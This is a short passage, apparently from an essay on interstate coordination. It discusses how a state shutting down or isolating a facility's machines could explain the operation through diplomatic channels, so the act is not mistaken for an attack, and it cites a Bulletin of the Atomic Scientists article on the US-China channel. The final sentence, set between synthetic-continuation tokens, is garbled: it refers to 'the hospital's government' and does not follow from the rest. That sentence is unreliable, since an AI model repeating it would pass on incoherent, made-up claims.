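The region's protector might mistake the operation for an attack by the assisting state. EconoTimes reports that Christopher LaRoche, writing about the American and Chinese channel in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that a technical event could look like an attack without shared criteria. If the protector and the assisting state were China and the United States, the assisting state could use their channel to explain the operation beforehand. Other pairs of states would have to use their embassies.

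If the regional authorities refuse to help, the government may still manage to keep the hall off the internet, but it could not assure the hospital's government that the machines were off.
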